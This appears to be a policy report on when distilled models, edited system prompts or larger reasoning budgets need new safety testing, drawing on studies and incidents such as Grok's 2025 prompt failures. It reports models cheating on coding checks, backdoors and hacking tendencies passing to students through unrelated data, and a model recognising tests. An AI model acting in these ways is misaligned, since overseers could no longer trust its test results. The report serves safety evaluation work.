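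Claude Haiku 5.5, from October 2026, shows an even sharper split between tests. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Haiku 5.5 beat the larger Sonnet 5 on ExploitGym, a short test of writing attack code. But it completed only 3.3% of a set of multi-stage challenges that test whole attacks, compared with 46.1% for Sonnet 5.5 and 67.6% for Opus 5.5.

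Google's Flash models have also outscored larger ones on some tests. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026) reports that the model scored 76.2% on a command-line coding test, ahead of the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro at 70.3%. It also led on tasks that involve many tools, by 83.6% to 78.2%, but trailed on expert questions and abstract puzzles. These are general tests, but the skills they measure are useful in a cyberattack. Google DeepMind still relied on 3.1 Pro's safety results, after concluding that Flash did not perform materially better in the dangerous domains. Earlier Gemini 3 models had reached the alert threshold for cyberattack, an early warning set below the critical level, so the company ran extra cyberattack tests on 3.5 Flash and found that it remained below the critical level.

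Three months later, the company gave a Flash model its own full assessment. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) reports that some experts got accurate, actionable help from the model at every stage of two scenarios for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear harm. Average scores were modest and the model needed expert steering, so the company placed it above the alert threshold but below the critical level. The model was stronger than 3.1 Pro on situational awareness, which includes recognising when it is being tested.

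The developers classified their small models as follows:

| Small model | Evidence the developer relied on | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, October 2025 | Its own automated tests | ASL-2, below Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, December 2025 | Results for Gemini 3 Pro | Unlikely to reach any critical level |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, May 2026 | Results for Gemini 3.1 Pro, plus its own cyber tests | Unlikely to reach any critical level |
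| GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna, July 2026 | Joint system card with the larger Sol | High in cyberattack and in biology and chemistry, the same as Sol |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, August 2026 | Its own full assessment | Below all critical levels, with alerts in two domains |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, September 2026 | Results for Gemini 3.7 Flash | Unlikely to reach any critical level |

One reason for the exceptions is that a new small model may benefit from better training methods than an older large one. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* describes the mid-sized Terra as competitive with GPT-5.5, the previous flagship, at half the price. Specialised training can have a similar effect. Google's *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber* calls Flash Cyber the company's most capable cybersecurity model, even though it belongs to the cheap Flash line.

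Low prices matter too, because a user can afford more attempts. Google DeepMind (2026) let its security agent call an earlier version, 3.5 Flash Cyber, up to five times for each final report. The agent did about as well as much larger models on CyberGym, a test involving software flaws, although the larger models' scores were reported by their own developers. If one attempt succeeds 30% of the time, at least one of five independent attempts will succeed 83% of the time. The agent must still identify the successful attempt, so its real gain would be smaller.

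Models from a more capable class still outperform those from a less capable class in many comparisons. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Opus 5, which belongs to a less capable class, on almost all of its cyber tests. But a developer needs to check that this pattern holds in each dangerous domain before relying on it.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A student can also pick up a teacher's habits from data that show no sign of them. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the basic experiment on small open models. They told a teacher that it loved an animal, such as cats, and asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discarded answers that contained anything else and fine-tuned a student on 10,000 of the remaining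 lists, without showing it the instruction about the animal. The student often named the teacher's favourite animal when asked for its own.

*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports that the original work found that a teacher's trait passes to the student as long as the two share a base model. A short calculation shows why. Both models start from weights θ₀, and a small change δ gave the teacher its trait. On any prompt, the teacher's output differs from the student's by about Jδ, where the matrix J describes how the output responds to each weight. One small training step to reduce the squared difference moves the student's weights by ηJᵀJδ, where η is the step size. The dot product of that movement with δ is η‖Jδ‖², which cannot be negative. The step therefore never moves the student away from the teacher's trait, even if the prompts are only about numbers.

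The guarantee does not hold if the student starts from different weights. A smaller model's matrices have different shapes from a larger model's, so it cannot start from the same weights unless the developer made it by cutting down the larger model. Subliminal learning should therefore be a bigger concern when a company trains a new version on the outputs of an older one of the same size. However, different starting weights may not fully prevent traits from passing between models. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites a newer result in which traits passed between different models when the prompts covered a broad range of subjects, as they do in commercial distillation.

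The effect is also fragile. Nief and colleagues trained a student on numbers generated by a wolf-loving teacher, using LoRA updates of different ranks. Wolves appeared in 50.4% of the student's answers at rank 32, but in only 1.0% at rank 2 and 10.3% at rank 512, compared with 8.9% before training. The effect vanished when they trained all the weights, as a developer building a commercial model probably would. When they removed the system prompt used in training, the 50.4% fell to 12.9%, so a tester who used a different prompt could easily miss an inherited trait.

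Later experiments have tested traits other than favourite animals. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), students learned simple abilities, such as counting letters, from unrelated data. They also picked up a tendency to hack and a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only after a trigger. The students never matched their teachers, and one ability transferred strongly only when the students trained on the teacher's probabilities. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a trait can pass to a student through a judge model's scores, even though the student sees only its own answers. Developers commonly use such judges in post-training.

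Testing the student for the teacher's exact trait may not be enough either. Zhao and Zhong (*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, 2026) found that students sometimes developed a preference similar but not identical to the teacher's. The strength of the teacher's trait is a useful warning sign when the models are closely related. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), it explained 73.8% of the variation in how students ranked for transfer, but only 12.2–43.8% when the student came from a separate pre-training run.

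These experiments show that removing suspicious examples from the teacher's answers cannot guarantee that the student won't pick up the teacher's unwanted behavior. None of them shows that a released "mini" model has acquired a dangerous behavior in this way.

### Refusals in distilled reasoning models

A student model can also pick up habits from the visible content of its teacher's answers. *R1dacted* tested the six R1 students on 10,030 prompts about subjects that R1 censors. In one example, a student introduced itself as DeepSeek-R1 and then refused a question about Tiananmen Square, although another company had made its base model.

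A distilled model may also inherit its teacher's way of deciding whether to refuse. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) found that, for some prompts, whether the Llama-based student with 8 billion parameters refused depended on the first sentence of its reasoning. A Qwen-based student showed the same pattern, although the two students shared only a teacher. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b reached its decision more gradually.

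Two 2025 papers each use two measures of refusal on risky questions in Chinese. *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* covers R1, and *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* compares the six distilled models with the models they were built on.

| Model | Refusal, measure 1 | Refusal, measure 2 | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 67.60% | 67.17% | 0% |
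| Base models, average | 60.65% | 55.58% | 5.58% |
| Distilled students, average | 59.36% | 50.65% | 3.13% |
| Students after extra safety training, average | 66.92% | 65.88% | 1.55% |

The distilled models refused slightly less often than their base models, Qwen and Llama, and much less often than their teacher, R1. But they also gave fewer harmful answers than their base models, so a lower refusal rate need not mean more harm. A tester would have been wrong to assume that they behaved like either R1 or their base models. Extra safety training after distillation raised their refusal rates above those of the base models.

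A company's smaller model can behave better than its larger models on some safety tests and worse on others. In tests where models could cheat by writing code that merely passes the checks, Claude Haiku 4.5 cheated 6% of the time and Sonnet 4.5 1%. On impossible tasks, where cheating was the only way to succeed, Haiku cheated 30% of the time and Sonnet 53%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Haiku 4.5* reports a lower overall rate of misaligned behaviour for Haiku 4.5 than for Sonnet 4.5 or Opus 4.1.

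### When the parent is below the threshold

A small model's parent is the larger or earlier model whose test results its developer relies on. If the parent is well below a capability threshold, it is reasonable to presume from its results that the small model lacks the dangerous capability, provided that the parent's helpful-only version was thoroughly tested and the small model had no special training in the dangerous domain.

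The gap between the parent model's score and the danger threshold also matters. Haiku 4.5 beat Sonnet 4 by 0.16 on one virology task. If the threshold were 0.80, a smaller model that beat its parent by that much would stay below it if the parent scored 0.60, but not if the parent scored 0.70. Short automated tests in each dangerous domain would catch most such unexpected gains. Anthropic ran these tests on Haiku 4.5 without trials involving human participants, which shows that a developer can check a small model without a full assessment.

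The parent model's test results are little help in predicting a smaller model's refusals. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) relies on 3.7 Flash's test results for dangerous capabilities, but the new model scored 5.4 percentage points worse on an automated multilingual safety test. The company found that the losses were overwhelmingly false alarms or minor cases. It learned this only by testing the new model's behaviour separately.

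### When the parent is above the threshold

A dangerous parent model provides no evidence that the smaller model distilled from it is safe. The developer can give the smaller model the parent's classification or run tests to show that it belongs in a lower one.

OpenAI has mostly taken a cautious approach. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) classifies all three sizes as High, with safeguards adapted to what each model can do. In May 2026, GPT-5.5 Instant became the first of the company's fast Instant models to receive that classification.

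Anthropic took the other route with Haiku 4.5, which spared users of a cheap model some restrictions. The reliability of its conclusion depended on the quality of the automated tests. Government testers had examined earlier models before release but did not test this one, because Anthropic did not consider it a frontier model. Haiku 4.5 also could not have relied on the larger Claude models' results under Campos's example, because he requires similar mitigations and Haiku 4.5 had lighter safeguards.

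Anthropic set Haiku 5.5's safeguards domain by domain. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Launches Claude Haiku 5.5, Cutting The Cost Of Its Smallest Model* reports that its biology safeguards match those of Opus 5 and Sonnet 5.5, while its cyber safeguards are looser than those on other recent models. The 3.3% result on multi-stage challenges supports the looser cyber safeguards, but the ExploitGym result suggests that the model could still help with single steps of an attack.

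### When the parent comes from another company

The case for carrying over test results is weakest when one company distills another company's model. The student may combine its base model's knowledge with a reasoning method learned from the teacher, so neither model's score is an upper limit on the student's. For example, a base model might know the relevant chemistry but fail at long plans, and the teacher's worked solutions could teach it to plan. The company training the student also usually lacks the teacher's helpful-only test results.

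Safeguards outside the weights do not pass to the student either. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that in DeepSeek's own tests, about 10% of R1's answers were unsafe with the company's external risk controls and more than 20% without them. Anyone who downloads a student runs it without such controls unless they add their own.

European rules may not require new tests for a distilled model, because distillation normally falls far below the Commission's one-third threshold for modified models. The company that releases the student should therefore assess it as a new model and test for any faults already known in the teacher.

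## Is a new system prompt a new model?

A new system prompt can change how a model behaves towards everyone who uses a product, but it seldom changes what the model can do. Unlike distillation or quantization, it does not change the model's weights. In July 2025, a few added lines of instructions were enough to make Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, publicly praise Hitler within a day. Whether earlier test results still hold under a new prompt therefore depends on which safety claim they support.

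### How a system prompt reaches the model

Each time a user sends a message, the company's software gives the language model one long sequence of text, made up of the system prompt, the conversation so far and the new message, with markers between the parts. The model then computes P(next word | s, u; w), the probability of each possible next word, where s is the system prompt, u is the conversation including the new message, and w is the model's weights. Training changes w, while editing the system prompt changes s, which is part of the calculation for every user of that product.

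Nothing in this calculation ranks the system prompt s above the user's message u. Developers create the ranking in post-training, by giving the model conversations in which the two conflict and rewarding answers that follow the system prompt. A bank that builds an assistant needs its rules to hold when a customer asks the model to ignore them. According to *Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's published order puts its own instructions first, then those of the company building on the model, then the user's. Each party normally sees only its own layer. The ranking is a learned tendency and can fail. The paper also cites studies in which models struggled to enforce complex rules, particularly in long conversations.

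The system prompt is ordinary text that the software sends with each request, so an edit can take effect within minutes and needs no training run. That makes editing it the fastest way to correct a fault, and OpenAI tried this first when its GPT-4o update began flattering users. It also means that no technical step forces anyone to review an edit. in.gr's *«Οδηγίες συστήματος»* (2026) reports that the prompts a hobbyist in Iceland, Ásgeir Thor Johnson, extracted from popular chatbots run from 2,300 to 27,000 words each.

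### Grok and South Africa

In early 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok named Musk and Donald Trump as leading sources of misinformation on the social network X. Its answers then softened, and xAI admitted that a change to the system prompt had shielded the two men. According to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025), the company blamed a former OpenAI employee. Grok's answers stayed softer even after xAI removed the instruction.

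At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone at xAI changed the prompt for Grok's reply account on X. xAI said that the change was unauthorised and that it directed Grok to give a specific answer on a political topic. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025) describes the result, which lasted a few hours. When a baseball podcast asked for a player's statistics, Grok gave them and then discussed white farmers in South Africa. Another user asked about a picture of a dog and got a similar reply.

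xAI restored the earlier prompt and promised three measures. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and its revision history, tighten its reviews so that no employee could edit a prompt alone, and have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock. IT-Online quotes the company's promise that the public could comment on every prompt change.

The edit may have had a side effect. On 15 May, Grok cast doubt on the figure of six million Jews murdered in the Holocaust, calling it a "mainstream" number that might serve political ends. Grok said its temporary instructions included general scepticism about mainstream narratives, and The Decoder suggests that it applied this to the Holocaust too. But a chatbot's description of its own prompt is weak evidence, and xAI had not confirmed a link.

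### The July posts

Over the 4 July weekend, xAI edited the published prompt again. The new version instructed Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", as Czopek (2025) reported in PolitiFact's *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* It also instructed Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased, according to *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). On 8 July, Grok posted antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler".

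Axios' *Musk breaks silence on Grok's Nazi bender* (2025) quotes Musk's first explanation, that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports the more specific cause that xAI gave later. According to xAI, engineers updated code that ran before Grok received a post at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, and the update unintentionally added a set of old instructions that the company had retired. The instructions were live for 16 hours, until xAI switched off Grok's replies on X.

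To find the harmful lines, xAI ran ablations, meaning that it varied the instructions and watched whether the behaviour went away. Willison (2025) reproduces the three lines that the company blamed:

- one that described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct"
- one that began "Understand the tone, context and language of the post"
- one that began "Reply to the post just like a human, keep it engaging"

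According to xAI, these lines led Grok to set aside its values to be engaging, and to reinforce whatever views a thread already contained, including hate speech. The second and third lines are ordinary style advice, and a careful reviewer might well have approved them. Only a test with hostile threads would have exposed the problem.

xAI deleted the old instructions, rebuilt the system around them, and replayed the posts that had set Grok off. It added that the cause was independent of the underlying language model and that no other service using Grok's models was affected. Musk's view was different. He wrote on 12 July that he had spent hours trying to fix Grok through its prompt but that "too much garbage" was coming in from the foundation model, according to Maginative. Both can be right, if the training data taught the model to imitate extremists and the instructions made the imitation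 likely.

The company's account also doesn't explain the first posts, which Agence Europe's *Poland officially asks EU to use DSA to investigate anti-Semitic posts* dates to the preceding weekend, before the 16 hours began. The "politically incorrect" line was already in use then, so it may have contributed. xAI gave no measurements that would show whether it did. On 15 July, the company brought back an earlier prompt that again allowed politically incorrect claims.

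### What regulators did

Regulators responded to the July posts faster than most testing rules would have required. On 9 July, a Turkish court blocked some of Grok's content over insults to President Erdoğan, to the founder of modern Turkey and to religious values. Reuters' *Turkey blocks X's Grok content for alleged insults to Erdogan, religious values* (2025) calls this the country's first such ban on an AI tool. The same day, Poland's digital minister asked the European Commission to investigate X under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. According to Swindle's *Twitter AI's Spree of Antisemitic Answers Provokes European Union Meeting* (2025), the Commission summoned xAI's representatives to a meeting on 15 July. On 19 September, it sent X formal questions that covered the antisemitic posts.

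In January 2026, the Commission opened a case about sexual deepfakes. The case also covers whether X submitted a risk assessment before adding Grok's functions to the platform, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *X faces probe over Grok roll-out in EU*. The duty to submit one applies to functions with a critical impact on the platform's risks, whether or not the model's weights have changed. Nobody has yet established whether rewriting a system prompt could trigger the duty.

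### Two cases from 2026

In April 2026, a change to a system prompt made Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, perform worse. Claude Opus 4.7 tends to write at length, so Anthropic added a limit of 25 words between tool calls and 100 words for final answers, unless the task needed more. Weeks of internal testing showed no loss of quality, and the company released the change with the model on 16 April. After users complained, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. One of these tests showed a drop of 3% for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the limit on 20 April.

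Anthropic does not explain how the prompt had this effect. Shorter notes between steps may leave the model less to work from, because those notes become part of its input for later steps. The prompt explains only some of the complaints, which had begun in early March. Anthropic traced the rest to a lower default reasoning effort and a bug that discarded earlier reasoning. InfoQ (2026) blames a test suite that was too narrow and staff using different builds from the public.

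Anthropic plans to run a broad set of tests on each model whenever it edits Claude Code's system prompt. It will also keep measuring the effect of each line, limit instructions written for one model to that model, and gradually release changes that might reduce the model's ability. Limiting instructions this way implies that a prompt's effect depends on the model's weights, so results for a prompt on Opus 4.6 may not hold on Opus 4.7.

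In the other case, a system prompt influenced training, and OpenAI used another prompt to fix the result. ChatGPT offered a "Nerdy" personality, a system prompt asking for playful language. During reinforcement learning, playful answers earned higher ratings, and the models started to mention goblins and gremlins, eventually even for users who had not chosen that personality. OpenAI noticed the trend in November 2025. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman's ChatGPT Couldn't Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) reports that OpenAI then instructed its latest model never to talk about goblins, raccoons, pigeons and other creatures unless clearly relevant. The tendency presumably remains in the weights, so a customer who uses the model with a different prompt gets the habit without the fix. This habit was harmless, but a dangerous one fixed this way could return in the same way.

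### Experiments that change only the prompt

Incidents show that a system prompt can matter, but several things usually change at once. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) gave 13 models the same requests and varied only the system prompt. They wrote eight kinds of prompt, including ones that prioritized refusing, answering or asking for clarification. Each kind had three levels of clarity: vague, explicit, and explicit with a default action for uncertain cases.

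A model can refuse more harmful requests because it recognises them better or because it refuses more of everything. To separate the two, Gupta and Tanwisuth used signal detection theory, a method from psychology. Let H be the share of unsafe requests that a model refuses and F the share of safe requests that it wrongly refuses. The function z turns a share into a position on the standard normal curve. Then:

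- d′ = z(H) − z(F) measures how well refusals separate unsafe requests from safe ones.
- c = −½[z(H) + z(F)] measures reluctance to refuse, so a lower c means more refusals of both kinds.

Clearer prompts lowered c step by step and left d′ almost unchanged:

| Clarity of the prompt | d′ (separation) | c (reluctance to refuse) | Answers that were refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 2.36 | 0.506 | 14.5% |
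| Explicit | 2.35 | 0.435 | 16.5% |
| Explicit with a default | 2.41 | 0.363 | 17.4% |

The kind of prompt mattered more. Average c was 0.302 for prompts that put refusing first and 0.553 for those that put answering first, and every model moved in the same direction. If d′ is 2.4 in both cases, a model fails to refuse about 18% of unsafe requests under the first kind of prompt and 26% under the second, while the share of safe requests it wrongly refuses falls from about 7% to 4%. A response that is not a refusal may still be a clarifying question or a safe alternative. Prompts had a small effect on d′ that varied from model to model.

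The general pattern is fairly well supported, because ten open-weight models each answered 850 requests under many prompts. There is much less evidence on GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which each answered only 28 to 30 requests. Another limitation is that a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, judged the answers. On 105 answers from the three frontier models, the final automated labels agreed with a human rater 69% of the time.

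*OffTopicEval* (2025), which tested whether assistants built for one job refuse requests outside it, found a similar split between ability and behaviour. The researchers divided a system prompt into eight paragraphs and added them one at a time. Accuracy on the assistant's own job barely changed, staying between 96% and 99% for Llama-3.3-70B, but refusals of off-topic requests varied widely. When the off-topic requests were disguised, a longer prompt raised Qwen-3 30B's refusal rate from 2.5% to 23.5%, but some models' refusal rates levelled off or fell when the prompt became very long.

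Where information appears in the prompt also affects a model's output. Neumann and colleagues told six commercial models from 2024 who the user was, for example a Christian or a trade union member, either in the system prompt or in the user's message. They then asked for descriptions of 50 demographic groups and measured, for each group, the gap between the most and least negative descriptions across audiences. The average gap was larger with the system prompt in five of the six models, by as much as 0.335 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That model described centrists as people who preserve exploitation when the system prompt identified the user as a socialist, but gave a neutral description when the user's message contained the same information.

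The position also affected decisions. The researchers asked the models to rank four cases, such as patients waiting for an organ, in each of 40 scenarios. Moving the user's identity from one position to the other changed the rankings in ways that comparing each position with a neutral baseline would have hidden. Chatbots that remember their users may add such details automatically, so a prompt can change from one user to the next without anyone at the company editing it.

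New York Times reporters used xAI's API to apply Grok's historical prompts to 41 political questions from a survey by NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago. According to FlowingData (2025), xAI's updates had by 11 July 2025 moved the answers to the right on more than half the questions, mostly those about government and the economy, and to the left on about a third, mostly those about social issues. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* reports that a business version without xAI's editorial prompts gave more neutral answers. The prompts evidently caused much of the slant, although xAI could not move all the answers in the direction Musk wanted.

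These experiments measure only the models' answers, not their actions. Gupta and Tanwisuth leave open whether their results extend to agents that use tools over many steps. Early snapshots of Claude Opus 4 readily obeyed harmful system prompts, which is the best warning on this question.

### The case for a new model, and the case against

One reason to treat a new prompt as a new model is that it can affect every conversation. A user who tricks a chatbot into hateful remarks affects one conversation, whereas xAI's stray instructions affected every reply that Grok posted on X for 16 hours. A prompt's effects are also hard to predict from its wording. xAI's instruction to match a post's tone and Anthropic's word limit both looked harmless, and weeks of testing at Anthropic found no problem with the limit. A company that tests retrained models before release has no obvious reason to skip those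 tests for a prompt that changes behaviour as much.

However, a new system prompt leaves the weights unchanged, and a good capability assessment has already tried many prompts. If a tester tries 50 prompts and reports the best score, another prompt of the same kind has a 1 in 51 chance of beating them all. API customers can usually write their own system prompts, so the developer must assume anyway that some will write bad ones. Requiring an assessment for each prompt would also mean thousands of assessments a day and slow the emergency edits that stop harm.

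The calculation is weaker than it looks, because a customer who spends months refining a prompt for one task isn't drawing at random, and 27,000 words leave room for a great deal of technical knowledge. The argument still supports the claim that a model cannot do something reasonably well, because that claim concerns the best result under any prompt. It is little help in predicting what the model will do by default. Before July 2025, testers could have shown that some prompt would make Grok praise Hitler, but they could not have concluded from this that Grok was about to do it unasked, because that depended on the particular prompt xAI was using.

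So each claim needs different treatment:

- The model cannot do X. Earlier results stand if testers searched widely for good prompts on a helpful-only version. They are doubtful if the testers used only the product's own prompt. Someone who tested Opus 4.7 inside Claude Code between 16 and 20 April would have slightly underestimated it.
- The model will not do X. The results hold for the prompts tested and others close to them. A rewritten prompt calls for new behavioural tests under its exact text, including hostile conversations.
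- The safeguards stop users from getting X. If a line in the prompt is itself the safeguard, deleting or rewording it voids the result. Filters outside the model mostly keep their value, unless the new prompt changes the form of the answers so much that the filters miss them.

A test under a single prompt can also mislead people who compare models. *RefusalBench* (2026) measured how often models refuse legitimate questions about biology, using one neutral prompt, and found rates from 0.4% for Amazon Nova Pro to 78.3% for Claude Opus 4.7. To check whether the prompt was driving the result, *RefusalBench* also tested five models with four alternatives, including no system prompt and an instruction to refuse when in doubt. A developer that reports a refusal rate should also test alternative prompts, or at least state the prompt it used.

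### Publishing the prompts

Outsiders can't tell whether a system prompt has changed if they have never seen it. In May 2025, xAI and Anthropic were among the few large AI companies that published theirs, according to Techyes' *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts*. Most other companies' prompts are known only through people who get chatbots to reveal their instructions, which the chatbots can get wrong.

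Because Grok's system prompts were public, reporters could connect the "politically incorrect" line to the July posts, and the Times could replay the old prompts. When Grok 4 came out that month, it searched for Musk's opinions before giving its own. xAI edited the prompt to require that Grok's answers come from independent analysis, and Willison found the change in the public record. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) reproduces a series of such edits that xAI made within a single week.

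A published prompt is an incomplete record of changes. In July, the harmful instructions came from code that added text to the prompt, so checking the published file would not necessarily have revealed them. Behaviour can also change while the prompt stays the same. In April 2025, Grok stopped repeating its criticism of Musk and Trump although xAI said that the prompt was unchanged, and The Decoder suspects further training or some other control. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) found that Grok 3's political answers in February 2026 differed from Grok 4.3's in July. The paper could not determine the cause from outside xAI, and nobody can repeat the comparison because Grok 3 is no longer available.

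The EU's Code of Practice requires a company to include the system prompt in the Model Report it gives the AI Office, as part of describing how it intends the model to operate. The AI Office can then compare later versions with this prompt, but the requirement does not make the prompt public. A company can edit its prompt daily, while regular updates to the report come every six months, so the AI Office's copy can be out of date. A new prompt could require an earlier update if it changes the model's propensities, although the Code's examples do not mention prompts.

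The Code would also have fitted Grok's posts poorly, even if its duties had applied in time. The risks that every signatory must assess are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattack and harmful manipulation. Hate speech from a chatbot is not obviously one of them, which helps explain why Poland and the Commission turned to the law on platforms.

A record of the full text that reaches the model, with the date, the product and the version of the weights, would show both changes behind xAI's failures in 2025, one an employee's edit and the other an accidental addition by other software. Software can compare that text with the last approved version before each release and hold back any change until someone has tested it. This takes far less work than a capability assessment and doesn't require the company to publish anything.

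## What happens when reasoning budgets or tools change?

Unlike a new system prompt, which mostly affects a model's behavior, a larger reasoning budget or better tools mostly change what the model can do. The gain can be as large as that from a new model, even though the weights stay the same. Earlier capability results still hold if the testers used budgets and tools at least as good as those in the released product. But budgets keep growing and tools keep improving after release, which is why the EU's Code of Practice gives both as examples of how a model's capabilities can change.

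### Three ways to spend more computation

Developers and users can spend extra computation on a task in three ways:

- **Longer reasoning.** The model writes more intermediate steps before it answers, so it can split a problem into parts, notice a mistake and start again. Reinforcement learning of the kind DeepSeek used for R1 teaches a model to do this well.
- **Many attempts with selection.** The model tries the same task several times, and a person, a program or the model itself picks one result.
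- **Longer agent runs.** The model works with tools over hundreds of steps. When the record of its work outgrows the text it can read at once, the scaffold can replace the older part with a summary, which engineers call compaction.

Repeated attempts raise a model's score only to the extent that it can pick out a correct answer. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* reports that the model behind the product scored 41.6% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many fields, and 44.4% when it made up to eight attempts and submitted the one it was most confident in. If the attempts had been independent, at least one of eight would have been right on 98.6% of the questions. They were probably far from independent, since a model that lacks a fact tends to lack it every time. A model's confidence is also an imperfect guide to which answer is right.

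The broadest comparison of budgets is *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. The researchers ran six Anthropic and OpenAI models on five public tests with far more tokens than usual. They let the models submit answers repeatedly and counted a task as solved if any submission was correct.

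| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 |
| TerminalBench, command-line tasks | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, software engineering | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 |
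| HealthBench, medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 |

The gain from a larger budget depended heavily on the kind of task. On HealthBench, a budget more than 600 times larger made almost no difference. Scores on the two software tests also rose little, but the usual budgets for those tests were already large.

Feedback explains part of the difference. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25.2 points when the software marked each answer right or wrong, and 9.3 points when it did not. An attacker trying to break into a computer gets this kind of feedback automatically, because the attempt either works or fails. Someone following a laboratory protocol may wait weeks to learn whether it worked. Larger budgets therefore probably matter more for cyberattacks than for biology, although none of these tests measured dangerous biology.

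### Cyberattack tests at different budgets

AISI has measured the effect most thoroughly in cybersecurity. In its narrow tasks, a model must find and exploit a weakness to retrieve a hidden text. AISI also built The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

For the narrow tasks, AISI calculates an 80% time horizon. This is the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time, with length measured by how long a skilled human needs.

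| Tokens per attempt | Result |
|---|---|
| 2.5 million | Time horizon of about 2 hours for the most capable models |
| 10 million to 50 million | About 8% of narrow tasks solved only in this range |
| 30 million | Smallest budget with which any model completed The Last Ones |
| 50 million | Time horizon of about 14 hours for the most capable models |
| 100 million | Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts |

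Most of these figures come from AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026), which also explains why a low token limit makes a model look less capable on the longest tasks. The number of tokens a task needs grows roughly in line with the time it takes a person. A task that takes a person an hour takes a model millions of tokens, and one that takes a week takes billions, so a fixed budget runs out on the longest tasks first.

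AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that each doubling of the token budget adds about the same number of percentage points to the success rate on the narrow tasks. In its illustration, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million. That is about 5.4 points for each of the 4.6 doublings.

Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model announced in April 2026, was the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated network attack with 32 steps. It finished 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, its performance was still improving at the limit of 100 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues later analysed a newer checkpoint of the same model, whose average progress levelled off before the limit, short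 of all 32 steps. The simulated network had no active defenders and did not penalise actions that would set off alarms, so success doesn't show that a model could attack a well-defended company.

### A tenfold budget, worked through

Suppose a developer tests a model on AISI's narrow tasks with 2.5 million tokens per attempt and measures a time horizon of 2 hours. Its policy requires stronger safeguards at 8 hours, so the model appears to have a wide margin. The developer then releases it in a product that allows 25 million tokens per task. The published figures allow a rough estimate of the new horizon:

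1. Between 2.5 million and 50 million tokens, the budget grows 20-fold and the horizon grows sevenfold, from 2 to 14 hours.
2. If the horizon grows as a power of the budget, the exponent is ln 7 / ln 20, or about 0.65.
3. A tenfold budget then multiplies the horizon by 10^0.65, or about 4.5.
4. The estimated horizon at release is about 9 hours, which is over the threshold.

The answer depends on which model's curve the developer uses. Over the same range of budgets, the time horizon of another recent model in AISI's data rose sixfold, from about 40 minutes to 4 hours. That gives an exponent of 0.60 and a horizon of about 7.9 hours, just under the threshold. Newer models tend to gain more from extra tokens, so an older model's curve will tend to underestimate a new model's horizon. Estimates at the long end of the scale are also uncertain, because AISI's earlier work on time horizons included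 only six tasks that take a human eight hours or more.

The estimate is good enough to show that the developer can't rely on the old result, but too rough to replace a new test. At a limit of 50 million tokens, AISI paid about $10 per attempt on average, so five attempts at each of 71 narrow tasks would cost around $3,550. That is far less than a trial involving human experts would cost, though a more expensive model would raise the total.

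A developer also needs a curve for the right domain. The same tenfold increase added an average of 11.7 points on FrontierMath, with a spread almost as large as the gain. McFadyen and colleagues used only 12 problems from that test.

### GPT-6 Astra on two harnesses

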